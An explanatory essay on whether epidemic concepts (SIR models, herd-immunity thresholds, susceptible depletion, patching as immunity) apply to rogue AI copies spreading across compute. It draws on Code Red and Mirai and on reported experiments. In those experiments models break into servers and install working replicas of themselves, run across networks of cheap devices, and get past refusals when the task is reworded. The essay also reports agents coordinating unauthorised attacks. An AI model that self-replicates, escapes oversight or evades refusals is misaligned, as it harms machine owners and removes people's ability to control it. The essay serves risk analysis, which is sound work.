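# Do immunity, herd thresholds and susceptible depletion apply to rogue AI on compute?

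## How does running out of susceptible hosts end an epidemic?

Susceptible depletion occurs when an outbreak slows and ends because too few hosts are left to infect. A host is whatever the infection lives in, such as a person for measles or a machine for a computer worm. Epidemiologists have had a mathematical account of this effect since 1927. It explains how an epidemic can rise steeply, peak and fade even though nobody has found a cure and the disease is as contagious as it was at the start.

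A rogue AI is an AI system that keeps running and acting outside the control of any person entitled to direct it. Such a system might copy itself onto computers that nobody has authorised it to use, and each copy might help to make others. Early growth would then look much like an epidemic, with every case producing several more. If the similarity lasted, the copies would eventually run short of machines to enter, and their number would fall without further effort from defenders. Whether it would last depends on the epidemic model's assumptions, some of which are not obvious from its three short equations.

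In *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics*, Kermack and McKendrick (1927) used a model to show that an epidemic can end while many people are still susceptible and the germ is unchanged, once the susceptible are too thinly spread among the immune. Writers of the time usually explained the end of an epidemic by saying that the disease had used up every susceptible person or that the germ had grown weaker.

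### Three groups, three equations

The model sorts a fixed population of N hosts into three groups. Susceptible hosts (S) can catch the infection. Infected hosts (I) have it and can pass it on. Removed hosts (R) have had it and play no further part, because they recovered with immunity or died. Hosts move in one direction only, from S to I to R, and the initials give the SIR model its name. In modern notation the equations are:

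dS/dt = −β × I × S/N

dI/dt = β × I × S/N − γ × I

dR/dt = γ × I

The left-hand side of each equation is how fast a group grows or shrinks, per day if time is measured in days. The rate β (beta) is how many contacts close enough to transmit the infection one infected host makes per day, so β × I is the number that all infected hosts make per day. A contact cannot cause a new infection if the other host already has the infection or has had it. The chance that a contact is with a susceptible host is S/N, so there are β × I × S/N new infections per day. The S equation subtracts this number and the I equation adds it.

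γ (gamma) is the share of infected hosts that leave the infected group each day. An infection lasts 1/γ days on average, so if a tenth of infected hosts leave each day, the average is ten days. Hosts that leave join the removed group, so the term γ × I is subtracted from the infected group and added to the removed group.

The running example is a population of 10 million hosts in which infections last 10 days on average and an infected host would infect three others if everyone it met were susceptible. So γ is 0.1 per day and β is 0.3 per day. The number of infections starts at one and at first doubles about every three and a half days.

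### The reproduction number and the threshold

The "three others" in the example is the basic reproduction number, R0, which is the average number of new infections that one infection causes when every host is susceptible. It equals the contact rate (β) times the average duration (1/γ), or β/γ. Despite the notation, it is unrelated to the size of the removed group. R0 can differ between populations and over time for the same germ, because it depends on how often hosts meet, how likely a meeting is to transmit and how long a host stays infectious (Ashby and Best, 2021, *Herd immunity*).

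Once some hosts are immune, part of every infected host's contacts go to waste. The average number of new infections per infection falls in proportion, to

effective reproduction number = R0 × S/N.

The second equation shows why this number decides everything. Taking out the common factor γ × I turns it into dI/dt = γ × I × (R0 × S/N − 1). The bracket is positive when the effective reproduction number is above one, and infections rise. It is negative when the number is below one, and infections fall. The turn comes when S/N equals 1/R0. At that point the immune share, counting everyone who is no longer susceptible, is

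herd immunity threshold = 1 − 1/R0.

For an R0 of 3, the herd immunity threshold is two thirds. At that level, each infected host makes three contacts that could transmit the infection, but on average two are with immune hosts, so only one new infection results. If more hosts are immune, each infection causes fewer than one new infection on average, and cases decline. Ashby and Best give thresholds of 50 to 75% for COVID-19, with R0 between 2 and 4, and 92 to 94% for measles, with R0 between 12 and 18.

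Health authorities mostly use the threshold to set vaccination targets, which must be higher if the vaccine does not always work. *Herd Immunity* (Fine, Eames and Heymann, 2011) gives the required coverage as (1 − 1/R0)/E, where E is the vaccine's effectiveness against transmission. With an R0 of 3 and an effectiveness of 80%, coverage has to reach 83%. At the same R0, vaccinating everyone does not stop the infection if effectiveness is below 67%.

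### Why an outbreak overshoots

An outbreak is at its largest when it reaches the threshold, and it continues after that. The table follows the running example from a single infected host to the end of the outbreak.

| Hosts infected so far | Still susceptible | Infected at that moment | Effective reproduction number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 million | 1 | 3.0 |
| 3.3 million | 6.7 million | 2.0 million | 2.0 |
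| 5.0 million | 5.0 million | 2.7 million | 1.5 |
| 6.7 million | 3.3 million | 3.0 million | 1.0 |
| 8.0 million | 2.0 million | 2.6 million | 0.6 |
| 9.4 million | 0.6 million | none | 0.18 |

The outbreak reaches the threshold about twelve weeks after it begins. The number of infected hosts peaks that day at 3 million, or 30% of the population, which matches the formula 1 − (1 + ln R0)/R0 in *Epidemic interventions* (Gog and Hollingsworth, 2021). About 300,000 hosts leave the infected group that day and as many join it. After that, each infection causes fewer than one new infection on average, at first only slightly fewer and later far fewer. But 3 million hosts are still infected when the decline begins, so the outbreak infects another 2.7 million before it ends. These infections beyond the threshold are called the overshoot.

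How far an outbreak goes in total is its final size, and a short argument about luck gives it. *Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures* sets the steps out plainly. Let z be the share of hosts that the outbreak infects in the end. There are then z × N infections, and each makes R0 transmissions on average, counting those wasted on hosts that are already immune. Spread at random over N hosts, that comes to R0 × z transmissions per host. When events fall at random with a known average, the chance that a particular host receives none of them is exp(−average), where exp is the exponential function. The hosts that receive none are exactly the hosts that escape, a share 1 − z. Hence

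z = 1 − exp(−R0 × z).

The equation can't be rearranged to isolate z, but repeated substitution finds it quickly. With R0 at 3, a first guess of z = 1 on the right-hand side gives 0.950. Substituting 0.950 gives 0.942, the next round gives 0.941, and the value settles at 0.940. An unchecked outbreak therefore infects about 94% of the 10 million hosts, leaving about 600,000 uninfected. Ashby and Best give 90% for the same R0, which is a loose rounding. Moll (2020), in *Lockdowns in SIR Models*, computes that 5.9% are never infected, which is consistent with the equation.

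The final-size equation does not include time. If contacts happened ten times as often and infections lasted one day instead of ten, R0 would still be 3 and the outbreak would still reach 94% of hosts, in about a tenth of the time. The equation also shows that z is always less than one when R0 is finite, so some hosts always escape infection, though very few do when R0 is large.

The overshoot is largest for moderately contagious infections. *Fundamental Bound on Epidemic Overshoot in the SIR Model* (Nguyen, Ozbay and colleagues, 2023) proves that it cannot exceed 29.8% of the population, and that it reaches this maximum when R0 is about 2.15. With a much higher R0, the outbreak infects most hosts before the peak and leaves few to infect afterwards. When R0 is near one, the whole outbreak is small, but the overshoot makes up about half of it. Kermack and McKendrick had already noticed this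 pattern. They found that if the number of susceptible hosts starts slightly above the threshold for an epidemic, it ends about as far below it. With an R0 of 1.1, for example, the herd immunity threshold is 9% of the population and the final size of the outbreak is just under 18%.

Two real epidemics fit this model only loosely. Kermack and McKendrick compared a curve from their equations, which kept the rates constant, with weekly plague deaths in Bombay in 1905 and 1906. The curve roughly followed the rise and fall in deaths, but they warned that the outbreak did not strictly meet any of their assumptions. Nguyen and colleagues tested the model on the first COVID-19 wave in Manaus, Brazil, where the virus spread with little restraint. They estimated R0 at about 2.3, for which the model predicts an overshoot of 29%, close to the 30% found in antibody surveys. But the model also predicts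 that infections peak once 57% of the population have been infected and that 86% are infected in total, whereas the surveys found 36% at the peak and about 66% in total. Uneven contacts or the restrictions that the city did impose could explain these gaps. Gog and Hollingsworth recommend the simple model as a benchmark for more elaborate ones and say that it is rarely fit for precise projections, which seems about right.

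### The five assumptions that do the work

The 67% and the 94% both rest on conditions that the equations build in silently. Five of them matter most.

1. **A closed population.** No new hosts arrive during the outbreak. Kermack and McKendrick justified this by the shortness of an epidemic compared with a human life. If susceptible hosts keep arriving, the infection need not die out and may settle at an endemic equilibrium, a steady level at which new infections balance removals.

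2. **Lasting immunity after infection.** A host that leaves the infected group never becomes susceptible again. If immunity wanes, as it does with whooping cough, the susceptible group slowly refills and another epidemic becomes possible.

3. **An unchanging pathogen.** Immunity to the infection in its early form is also immunity to it in its late form. If a variant gets around existing immunity, many removed hosts become susceptible again at a stroke, as patched machines might when an attacker finds a new exploit (a working method of using a software or configuration flaw to gain access).

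4. **Hosts gained only by contagion.** Every new infection comes from an infected host inside the population meeting a susceptible one. If infections also enter from elsewhere, an effective reproduction number below one keeps each chain of infection short but does not bring the total to zero.

5. **Even mixing.** All hosts are equally susceptible, and each is as likely to meet any one host as any other. If they are not, the immune share of the whole population no longer settles whether the infection can spread, because it may still find a well-connected or poorly protected part.

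All five have failed in public health practice. In a Stanford Engineering article, Julie Parsonnet lists among the obstacles to herd immunity against COVID-19 the movement of people, the virus's ability to live in non-human hosts and the steady appearance of variants. David Morens and his co-authors went further in 2022, arguing that the classical concept may not apply to COVID-19 at all. According to a summary by NIH, the US medical research agency, they would rather protect the population as well as possible without severe restrictions than aim for a numerical threshold.

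Uneven mixing can raise or lower the herd immunity threshold. Fine and colleagues give a simple case with two groups. Each infected member of a high-risk group infects five others in that group, while each infected member of a low-risk group infects one other in its own. R0 is 5, so the formula 1 − 1/R0 gives a threshold of 80% of the whole population. But infections can grow only in the high-risk group, so immunising 80% of that group alone would be enough. An outbreak has a similar effect, since it tends to reach the best-connected hosts early. Britton, Ball and Trapman (2020), in *The disease-induced herd immunity level for Covid-19 is substantially lower*, modelled a population with different ages and levels of social activity, and found that infection produces herd immunity at a substantially smaller immune share than the formula gives. Differences in social activity mattered more to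 this result than differences in mixing between age groups.

But an outbreak also leaves immune hosts clustered together. Every infected host except the first caught the infection from a neighbour, so immune hosts sit next to each other, and much of the protection they provide goes to hosts that are already immune. Hiraoka, Ghadiri and colleagues (2023), in *Strength and weakness of disease-induced herd immunity in networks*, compared the two effects. They simulated outbreaks on networks of 10,000 hosts with an average of six contacts each, then made the same number of hosts immune at random for comparison. In each case they measured the largest connected cluster of susceptible hosts, which is the most that a later infection could reach from one starting point.

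When all hosts had the same number of contacts, immunity from the outbreak protected less well than immunity at random. When contacts were purely random links, the clumping of immune hosts and the early loss of the best-connected hosts cancelled exactly. When the number of contacts varied more widely, the early loss of the best-connected hosts outweighed the clumping, and the outbreak left stronger protection than random immunity. Clumping was worse when links joined only near neighbours. The formula 1 − 1/R0 therefore has no general bias, and a modeller can't correct it without knowing who is in contact with whom.

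### Threshold, burn-out and indirect protection

Fine and colleagues complain that the literature uses "herd immunity" in several senses. As a result, three separate claims can be mistaken for one: that a threshold exists, that an outbreak ends by itself, and that partial protection shields the unprotected. These claims rest on different assumptions, and one can be false while the others are true.

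Whether infections replace themselves at a given moment depends on present contacts and present immunity, so a threshold can exist even if the population is not closed. *The Mathematics of Infectious Diseases* (Hethcote, 2000) reviews threshold theorems for the epidemic model and for an endemic version in which births supply new susceptible hosts and the disease can persist indefinitely. Measles in the United Kingdom is an example of a threshold in a population with births. Ashby and Best put R0 there at 15, which requires 93% immunity. Vaccination reached that level in 1992, and for the next ten years cases never rose above 500 a year, compared with at least 200,000 a year before the vaccine. Uptake then fell to 80% by 2004, and outbreaks returned. Births had added susceptible hosts throughout, and only continued vaccination had kept their number down.

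Burn-out is a forecast about the whole course of an outbreak, so it requires much stronger assumptions. The susceptible group must shrink and stay small, which requires a closed population, lasting immunity and an unchanging pathogen. The infection must also not be reintroduced from outside. A fall in cases doesn't prove that burn-out is under way. When the first COVID-19 waves receded in 2020, some commentators concluded that many countries had reached herd immunity. Blood tests then showed that in most places only about 5 to 10% of people had been infected, and cases surged again late in the year. Ashby and Best conclude that public health measures had cut contacts enough to push the effective reproduction number below one while nearly everyone was still susceptible.

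Indirect protection is the most modest of the three claims and the most robust, because it does not depend on reaching the threshold. Suppose a random half of the 10 million hosts in the running example are already immune. The effective reproduction number starts at 1.5, so an outbreak still takes off, but it infects about 58% of the unprotected hosts. With no prior immunity, it would have infected 94% of those same hosts, so the immune half lowers everyone else's risk by more than a third. Real vaccination programmes show the same effect. Fine and colleagues report that after some populations introduced newer vaccines against pneumococcal and *Haemophilus* bacteria, between one and two thirds of the fall in disease occurred in groups too old to have had the vaccine.

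Immune hosts protect others only if their immunity makes them less likely to catch or transmit the germ. A vaccine that only prevented illness would not protect unvaccinated people. Hosts protected by the immunity of others remain fully susceptible if the infection reaches them. Measles and mumps, for example, have broken out among university students who missed vaccination as children and then avoided the disease because the people around them were immune.

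## What counts as a host when the thing spreading is an AI model?

Each case of measles occupies one person, so the number of infections equals the number of infected people. Most computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, also run one copy per machine, because a copy is small and almost any machine with the right flaw can run it. An AI model is far larger and needs a great deal of processing to do anything useful. The number of copies may differ from the number of infected machines, since one copy may fill several machines or share a powerful one with many other copies.

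Hosts and copies therefore need separate counts. For a rogue AI, a host is any machine or account on which all or part of it runs. A unit is a working copy of the AI that can help create more copies. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, use "unit" in this sense in a theory of how populations of AI agents grow and decline. They count active AI systems, not machines, processes or calls to a model. Copying a model to a new computer, gaining compute (processors, memory and running time) or restarting a system does not by itself increase the population. The population grows only when an additional active system is running and can help add others. A controlling agent and the subagents it directs count as one unit if they act as one system.

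A population can also grow without copying, when an AI system that is already running joins it. Crawley and Tanaka give the example of an incident at OpenAI in which agents set up a message board inside the company's infrastructure, used it to share discoveries about security flaws, and coordinated unauthorised attacks on outside systems.

### What one more unit needs

A new unit needs the model's weights (the file of learned numbers that makes up the model), supporting software, enough memory and processing, and access to all of these for as long as it runs. An experiment by Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, gives an idea of the sizes. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could break into a server and install a working copy there. One of them was Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model, meaning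 anyone can download its weights. Its 122 billion weights take up about 119 GB.

The supporting software includes an inference server, which loads the weights and computes the model's output, and a harness, which passes instructions to the model and runs its commands. In Palisade's set-up, the weights had to fit in the memory of the graphics processors (GPUs) running the model. An H100, a data-centre GPU made by Nvidia, has 80 GB of memory, so this model needs two. The later and smaller Qwen3.6-27B ran on a single A100, an older Nvidia GPU.

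A machine with enough memory for some model does not necessarily have enough for a unit. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) ran a 768 MB model with one billion parameters on a cheap home computer with 4 GB of memory. He gave it a few rules and three devices to control. It followed the rules but then tried to switch on a garage light that did not exist. A model like that could run on a huge number of household gadgets without copying itself.

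A rogue AI could gain access by breaking into a machine, stealing credentials or paying. According to TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says*, researchers at the AI company Anthropic have raised the possibility of an AI that steals people's credentials for commercial AI services, and of one that covers its costs through a freelancing site. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* quotes them on another possibility, "a model that scams people for compute credits".

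The route affects how much the AI has to bring with it. With a stolen key to a commercial model, the provider supplies the weights, the inference server and the processors, and the AI needs only a modest machine to run its harness. A comment under the LessWrong post *personality self replicators* describes agents like this, which copy their instructions and habits but don't control the model they run on. This is why the definition of a host includes accounts.

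A model that can obtain compute can't necessarily get a copy of itself working on it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven leading models for its 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The models did consistently well at obtaining compute, for example by navigating a cloud provider's website, but struggled to copy themselves onto it and keep their access. Palisade's results show that newer models have become much better at copying themselves.

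### Many machines for one copy

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in AI models, published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026). The paper describes experiments on whether a rogue AI could run entirely on cheap household devices. The team networked 15 off-brand Android television boxes, which cost about $55 each, and split one model across them, Gemma4-26B-A4B, which has 26 billion learned numbers. It ran at 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, or roughly a thousand words an hour.

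Here one copy takes up 15 hosts, so a count of infected machines would overstate the number of copies fifteenfold. Splitting a copy across machines also makes it more fragile. Suppose that each machine has a 1% chance per day of dropping out for good, and that the copy stops when any of its machines does. The chance that all 15 last a day is 0.99 to the power of 15, or 86%, so the copy would have a loss rate of 14% a day, against 1% for a copy on one such machine. Spare machines would reduce the losses but use up still more hosts per copy.

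Slowness makes this worse, because a copy must survive long enough to set up the next one. From the measured speeds, Anthropic estimates that Gemma would need 71 to 150 hours on these boxes to get a model running on a new host, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. If each box has a 1% chance of dropping out per day, as assumed above, the chance that all 15 last that long is 64% for 71 hours and 39% for 150 hours. Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller model, would need 28 to 51 hours, while a conventional worm takes seconds.

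The same small model got inference running on 8 of the 9 hardware types the team tried, including Macs, hobbyist boards, ordinary servers and specialised AI chips from Google and AMD. This affects how many machines it could reach, because malware normally needs someone to adapt it to each new kind of processor. Michael Bailey, a cybersecurity professor at Georgia Tech, co-wrote a well-known study of Mirai, a 2016 botnet (a network of hijacked devices under common control). In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* he points out that Mirai already ran on many kinds of device, although people had to adapt it. He considers automating that work the new part, but doesn't think Anthropic demonstrated it "in a compelling way".

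Zhou and Freeman's team also estimated the computing capacity of a very large botnet, based on Kimwolf, which held more than two million devices at its peak. At 15 devices per copy, a botnet of that size could run about 133,000 copies of Gemma, with a combined output equal to that of about 40 H100s. At that rate, about 50,000 television boxes would match one H100. Servers of this class commonly hold eight H100s, so five servers would match the whole botnet.

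The comparison is rough and probably overstates the boxes' performance, because the team measured their speed on a local network, and boxes scattered across people's homes would exchange data more slowly. But a real rogue AI could choose better hardware, or leave the weights off most of the devices it entered, as Anthropic's team notes.

Tom's Hardware adds that infecting two million devices would take around 6,300 agent-years at the fastest set-up time. That figure is total labour, and the elapsed time could be much shorter because each new copy could help set up others. Growing from one copy to 133,000 takes 17 doublings, which would take 50 to 106 days if every copy needed 71 to 150 hours to set up another and nothing failed. Finding and entering 15 more devices for each new copy would add to that, as would failures and losses. Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days.

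### Many copies on one machine

A strong server has the opposite effect, because one host can hold many units. An inference server loads the weights once and answers many requests at the same time, so separate agents, each with its own task and notes, can share one loaded model. Under Crawley and Tanaka's definition, these agents are separate units if they act independently and each can help to add others. In Anthropic's comparison, a single H100 does the work of about 3,300 copies on television boxes.

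Such a population would also lose members in batches, not at the steady daily rate the epidemic model assumes. If hundreds of units share a server, they all disappear when its owner switches it off, and there may be no losses before then.

Crawley and Tanaka require every unit in a count to have a specified configuration, which includes the model, the tools and the resource budget. A population can mix several configurations, but the mix has to stay the same as the population's size changes. This condition matters here because a copy that produces a thousand words an hour and a copy with a share of an H100 each count as one unit, and adding them together gives a total that means little.

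### Infected machines that add no copy

Zhou and Freeman's team also tested whether a model could carry the process from machine to machine. They built a network of eight nodes in Google's cloud, each imitating an Android device and accessible without authentication. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, reached all eight nodes in four of five trials and seven in the other. At more than a terabyte, it was much too large to copy itself onto the nodes, so it ran on a separate server throughout and installed a far smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each node. No other open-weight model in the test could finish the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it.

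The eight infected hosts in those trials could count as anything from zero to eight new units. The eight copies of Llama hardly qualify, since no model of that size in the test could repeat the process alone. The agent software that moved from node to node might qualify if each instance worked separately. But every instance would have relied on GLM-5.2 for its reasoning, so switching off one server would have stopped them all.

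According to Saxton, the Anthropic researchers call these results an upper bound because of the open door. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) notes that the experiments did not show replication through commercial data centres either. Some models could complete the sequence, but none of them fitted on the target devices. Zhou and Freeman project that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer will reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Chris Canal, who runs the AI evaluation company EquiStamp, told Engadget that he would have guessed the summer of 2027.

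Bailey expects self-replicating models to arrive, but he doesn't think the term fits what Anthropic showed. He calls it "not full propagation" because a model split into fifteen pieces doesn't put a complete copy of itself on each new machine, as a worm does. That test is too narrow for studying how the population grows, because fifteen pieces that can together create another fifteen-piece copy have reproduced.

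His other point is stronger. He expects a real AI botnet to work like a dropper, a small program that gains a foothold and installs other code. Most hijacked devices would hold only a coordination tool that takes instructions from elsewhere in the network. Such a botnet could enter a million more devices without gaining any units, because these devices contribute network connections but very little computing.

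### From break-in to working replica

Palisade's experiment measured how often an agent that gains control of a machine goes on to install a working copy of a model there. Air and colleagues gave an agent a single instruction to break into a target server and install a complete model on it, then left it alone. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. The open-weight Qwen models copied their own weights. Anthropic's Claude models run only on their providers' servers and could not copy their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused the task.

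| Model | Weights copied | Runs | Full control of target | Working replica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | its own | 25 | 9 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | its own | 31 | 25 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | its own | 47 | 30 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 48 | 28 | 16 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen's | 36 | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen's | 37 | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 36 | 35 | 29 (81%) |

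OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 produced no replicas, and GPT-5.4 produced them in 33% of runs, again with Qwen's weights. Some models often refused the task. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused 77 of 124 times, though rewording the task could get around this.

Across the seven models in the table, 200 captured machines yielded 66 working replicas. Claude Opus 4 took over its target every time but almost never got a copy running on it. Counting every captured machine as infected would rank it ahead of Opus 4.6. The 81% for Opus 4.6 applies only to the first generation, because Opus 4.6 installed a Qwen model, and the next generation would spread at Qwen's rate.

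A replica that answers requests may still be unable to make another. Air and colleagues had replicas of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B attack new targets, and the replicas succeeded in 9% of runs at the second step and 6% at the third. In a separate test on rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, the researchers started Qwen3.6-27B once, on the first machine. It copied itself to the second, and each new copy then copied itself to the next machine, reaching the fourth after 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers then stopped the experiment. This one chain shows that copies of copies can replicate, but it isn't enough to estimate how often they succeed.

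To reach a reproduction number of one, a replica must last for about three attempts if 33% of them succeed, or about seventeen if 6% do. Air and colleagues put a replication at 30 to 60 minutes, so even seventeen attempts might fit into a day. They contrast this with the median of 10 days that companies take to detect an intrusion. On those figures, even a replica with the lower success rate has enough time to replace itself, provided there are seventeen suitable machines to try.

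The researchers supplied suitable machines for the experiment, planting one easy flaw in each. Each target also kept login details where an intruder could find them, and none had the firewalls, intrusion detection or other defences of a real company. The prompt gave the agent the target's address. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compares such test environments to "soft jelly". He also doubts that anyone could send 100 GB through a company network for every new host without being noticed. An expert in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* makes the same point about traffic, and thinks the largest models need too many resources to spread this way.

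Air and colleagues concede much of this. They reply that large transfers are routine wherever people work with AI models, which is true of places that own suitable GPUs but much less true of an ordinary office. Smaller models also need less traffic, and in some runs the agent downloaded the weights from a public site instead of sending them from the previous host. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes another AI-driven worm built in a research setting.

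Evidence of a self-sustaining population outside the laboratory is lacking. As of May 2026, O'Reilly knew of no case of anyone spreading a locally run language model in this way. NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?* reports that Zhou and Freeman wrote in October, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

### Measuring what is susceptible

Air and colleagues think the main real-world bottleneck would probably be finding reachable, vulnerable servers with suitable GPUs. Only a small fraction of internet-facing servers have such GPUs, so a count of machines with a given flaw would be a poor guide to how far a rogue AI could spread.

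For a rogue AI, S (the susceptible population in an epidemic model) should measure how many more copies could run, and how fast, on compute the AI can get into with its current means, rather than the number of hosts. A machine counts toward S only if the AI can gain access to it through a flaw, a credential or a payment. The machine also needs enough free memory for the model, alone or pooled with other machines over a fast enough connection, and must stay available long enough for a copy to start and do some work.

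How much 150 television boxes matter next to one server with eight H100s depends on how hosts are counted. If each device counts as one host, the boxes matter 150 times as much as the server. By memory, the boxes together could hold ten copies of Gemma. By speed, all 150 boxes together equal 0.3% of a single H100, and the server equals 400,000 boxes. A thousand smart plugs that can only pass messages along would add nothing to S, however badly their makers had secured them.

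Measured this way, a server with one unit on it is still partly susceptible if it has room for more, perhaps twenty more, whereas a person with measles can't catch it again while ill. Susceptibility also changes with the owner's workload. A server with an open flaw isn't susceptible while its owner's work fills the memory, but it becomes susceptible when the job ends.

The total also depends on the model. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B needs two H100s and Qwen3.6-27B needs one A100, yet the smaller model replicated more often in Palisade's test. A server with a single A100 could host only the smaller model. Air and colleagues expect capable models to keep shrinking and more GPUs to come into use. Both trends would increase the susceptible capacity even if the number of flawed machines stayed the same.

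## Does patching a machine work like immunising a person?

A patch is a software change that closes a particular flaw. Installing one takes a machine out of the susceptible group, much as a vaccine does for a person. The comparison works best for a worm that always uses the same exploit, such as Code Red. *Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and Brown, 2002) reports that on 19 July 2001 the worm infected more than 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours through a flaw in IIS, Microsoft's web server software. Microsoft had released a patch 23 days earlier. It fully protected machines against the worm, but too few people had installed it.

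### One worm, one flaw

Code Red picked internet addresses at random and tried its exploit on each. This comes close to the even mixing that the SIR model requires, since every address is equally likely to be next. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, described the spread with one equation:

da/dt = K × a × (1 − a)

Here a is the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected. K is the number of machines that one infected machine infects per hour at the start, when almost no others are infected. The factor (1 − a) is the chance that the next vulnerable machine an infected machine finds is still uninfected. The equation is the SIR model without the removed group. Staniford and colleagues assumed that infected machines stay infected, that nobody patches a machine or switches it off during the outbreak, and that K is the same for all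 machines.

The solution is an S-shaped curve. A K of 1.8 per hour fits the attack traffic of 19 July. At that rate, infections double about every 23 minutes at first, and the infected share goes from 10% to 90% in under two and a half hours. A timer in the worm's code stopped it from spreading at midnight UTC. Staniford and colleagues concluded that a few hours earlier it had already found most of the machines it was going to find.

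Some infected machines had wrong clocks and kept the worm alive, and on 1 August it began to spread again. This time K was only about 0.7. Because the code was the same, Staniford and colleagues inferred that the number of vulnerable machines had fallen to a little under 40% of what it had been.

A direct survey suggests that owners had patched fewer machines than this. Each day Moore and colleagues probed 10,000 of the addresses infected in July, and they found only 32% patched when the worm returned. The second outbreak reached about 275,000 addresses on its first day, roughly three quarters of July's total. Patching sped up only after that, and the patched share rose to 64%. On 14 August it was 66% in the United Kingdom but 13% in China.

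The single equation also misses something about the first outbreak. Attack traffic fell during the last few hours before midnight, and the equation's curve can only rise. Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002), in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, explained the fall with two factors. People were cleaning, patching, filtering and disconnecting machines while the worm was still spreading, and the worm's own traffic was overloading routers, which slowed its search. Their two-factor model is:

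dS/dt = −β(t) × S × I − dQ/dt

dI/dt = β(t) × S × I − γ × I

dR/dt = γ × I

dQ/dt = μ × S × J

β(t) = β0 × (1 − I/N)^η

S, I, R and γ mean the same as in the SIR model, but β is now a rate per pair of machines, so S is no longer divided by N. Q counts susceptible machines that were protected before the worm could infect them. J counts all machines infected so far, and μ (mu) sets how strongly news of the worm drives patching. Patching therefore speeds up as the outbreak grows and slows down when few unprotected machines are left. In the last line, the infection rate falls as infected machines clog the network, and η (eta) sets how sharply it falls.

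The values that Zou and colleagues chose give an R0 of 16, high enough for an SIR outbreak to infect practically every machine. By 19:00 UTC, the worm had infected only about 60% of the susceptible servers online in the two-factor model, whereas it was close to saturation in the simpler model.

The 60% figure is less certain than the mechanism behind it. Zou and colleagues chose their values to make the curve match the data, and a model with several adjustable rates can match many curves. They also read a graph by Moore and colleagues as showing that more than 150,000 infected machines had become inactive before midnight. But Moore and colleagues write that only "a few" machines dropped out during the day through patching, restarts or filtering. In their account, most stopped in the final hour because of the worm's timer.

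Zou and colleagues are right, though, that patching acts on both susceptible and infected machines. A patch protects a susceptible machine and, combined with a restart, it cured a machine that already had Code Red, whereas few vaccines can cure a patient who is already infected.

### What a patch leaves open

Immunity to measles protects a person however the virus arrives, whereas a patch closes one flaw and leaves any others open to an attacker with more than one exploit. Guan and colleagues make this point about their AI-driven worm, which works out a separate attack for each target.

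Unlike the protection from many vaccines, a patch does not wane. But the protection is in the installed software rather than the machine, so the flaw comes back if someone restores a backup from before the patch or starts a new server from an old system image (a saved copy of a whole installation).

The largest difference is that infection gives a machine no protection. A person who recovers from measles is immune, but a computer cleared of a worm still has the flaw that let the worm in, and may even be easier to infect than before. In August 2001, Code Red II, which used the same IIS flaw as the unrelated Code Red worm, left a backdoor (a hidden way in) on the machines it infected. Patching the flaw did not close the backdoor. In September a third worm, Nimda, spread partly through those backdoors. Staniford and colleagues report that among the machines that attacked one Californian laboratory,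 20,000 carried two of these three worms and 1,000 carried all three.

### Cleaned but still susceptible

Epidemiologists describe infections that leave no immunity with the SIS model, in which hosts go from susceptible to infected and back to susceptible:

dI/dt = β × I × (N − I)/N − γ × I

New infections balance recoveries when the infected share of hosts, I/N, equals 1 − 1/R0. This is also the formula for the herd immunity threshold, but here it gives a level of infection that persists for as long as conditions stay the same. With an R0 of 3, two thirds of hosts are infected at any one time.

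Zou and colleagues consider SIS unsuitable for a single worm because they think a machine is likely to be immune once someone has patched or cleaned it. That is true of patching, but Code Red shows that it isn't always true of cleaning. Restarting a computer wiped the worm from its memory but left the flaw in place. On 19 July, so many machines were attacking that many computers caught the worm while their owners were installing the patch.

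Mirai, the 2016 botnet, fits the SIS model better. It got into cameras, video recorders and home routers by trying common factory-set passwords, so the equivalent of a patch was a new password. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues) confirms that a restart removed it. The US government's *Heightened DDoS Threat Posed by Mirai and Other Botnets* (CISA, 2016) advised owners to disconnect the device, restart it and change the password before reconnecting it, because a device reconnected with its old password could quickly catch Mirai again. An Indian government alert, *Mirai Botnet affecting IoT devices* (Cyber Swachhta Kendra, 2016), puts the time to reinfection at minutes. A camera that restarts once a week and catches Mirai again ten minutes later would be infected 99.9% of the time.

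Antonakakis and colleagues tracked the botnet for seven months. It infected about 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000 in September 2016. In late November, a variant with a new exploit for home routers briefly pushed the total to 600,000. By the end of February 2017, the total had fallen to about 100,000.

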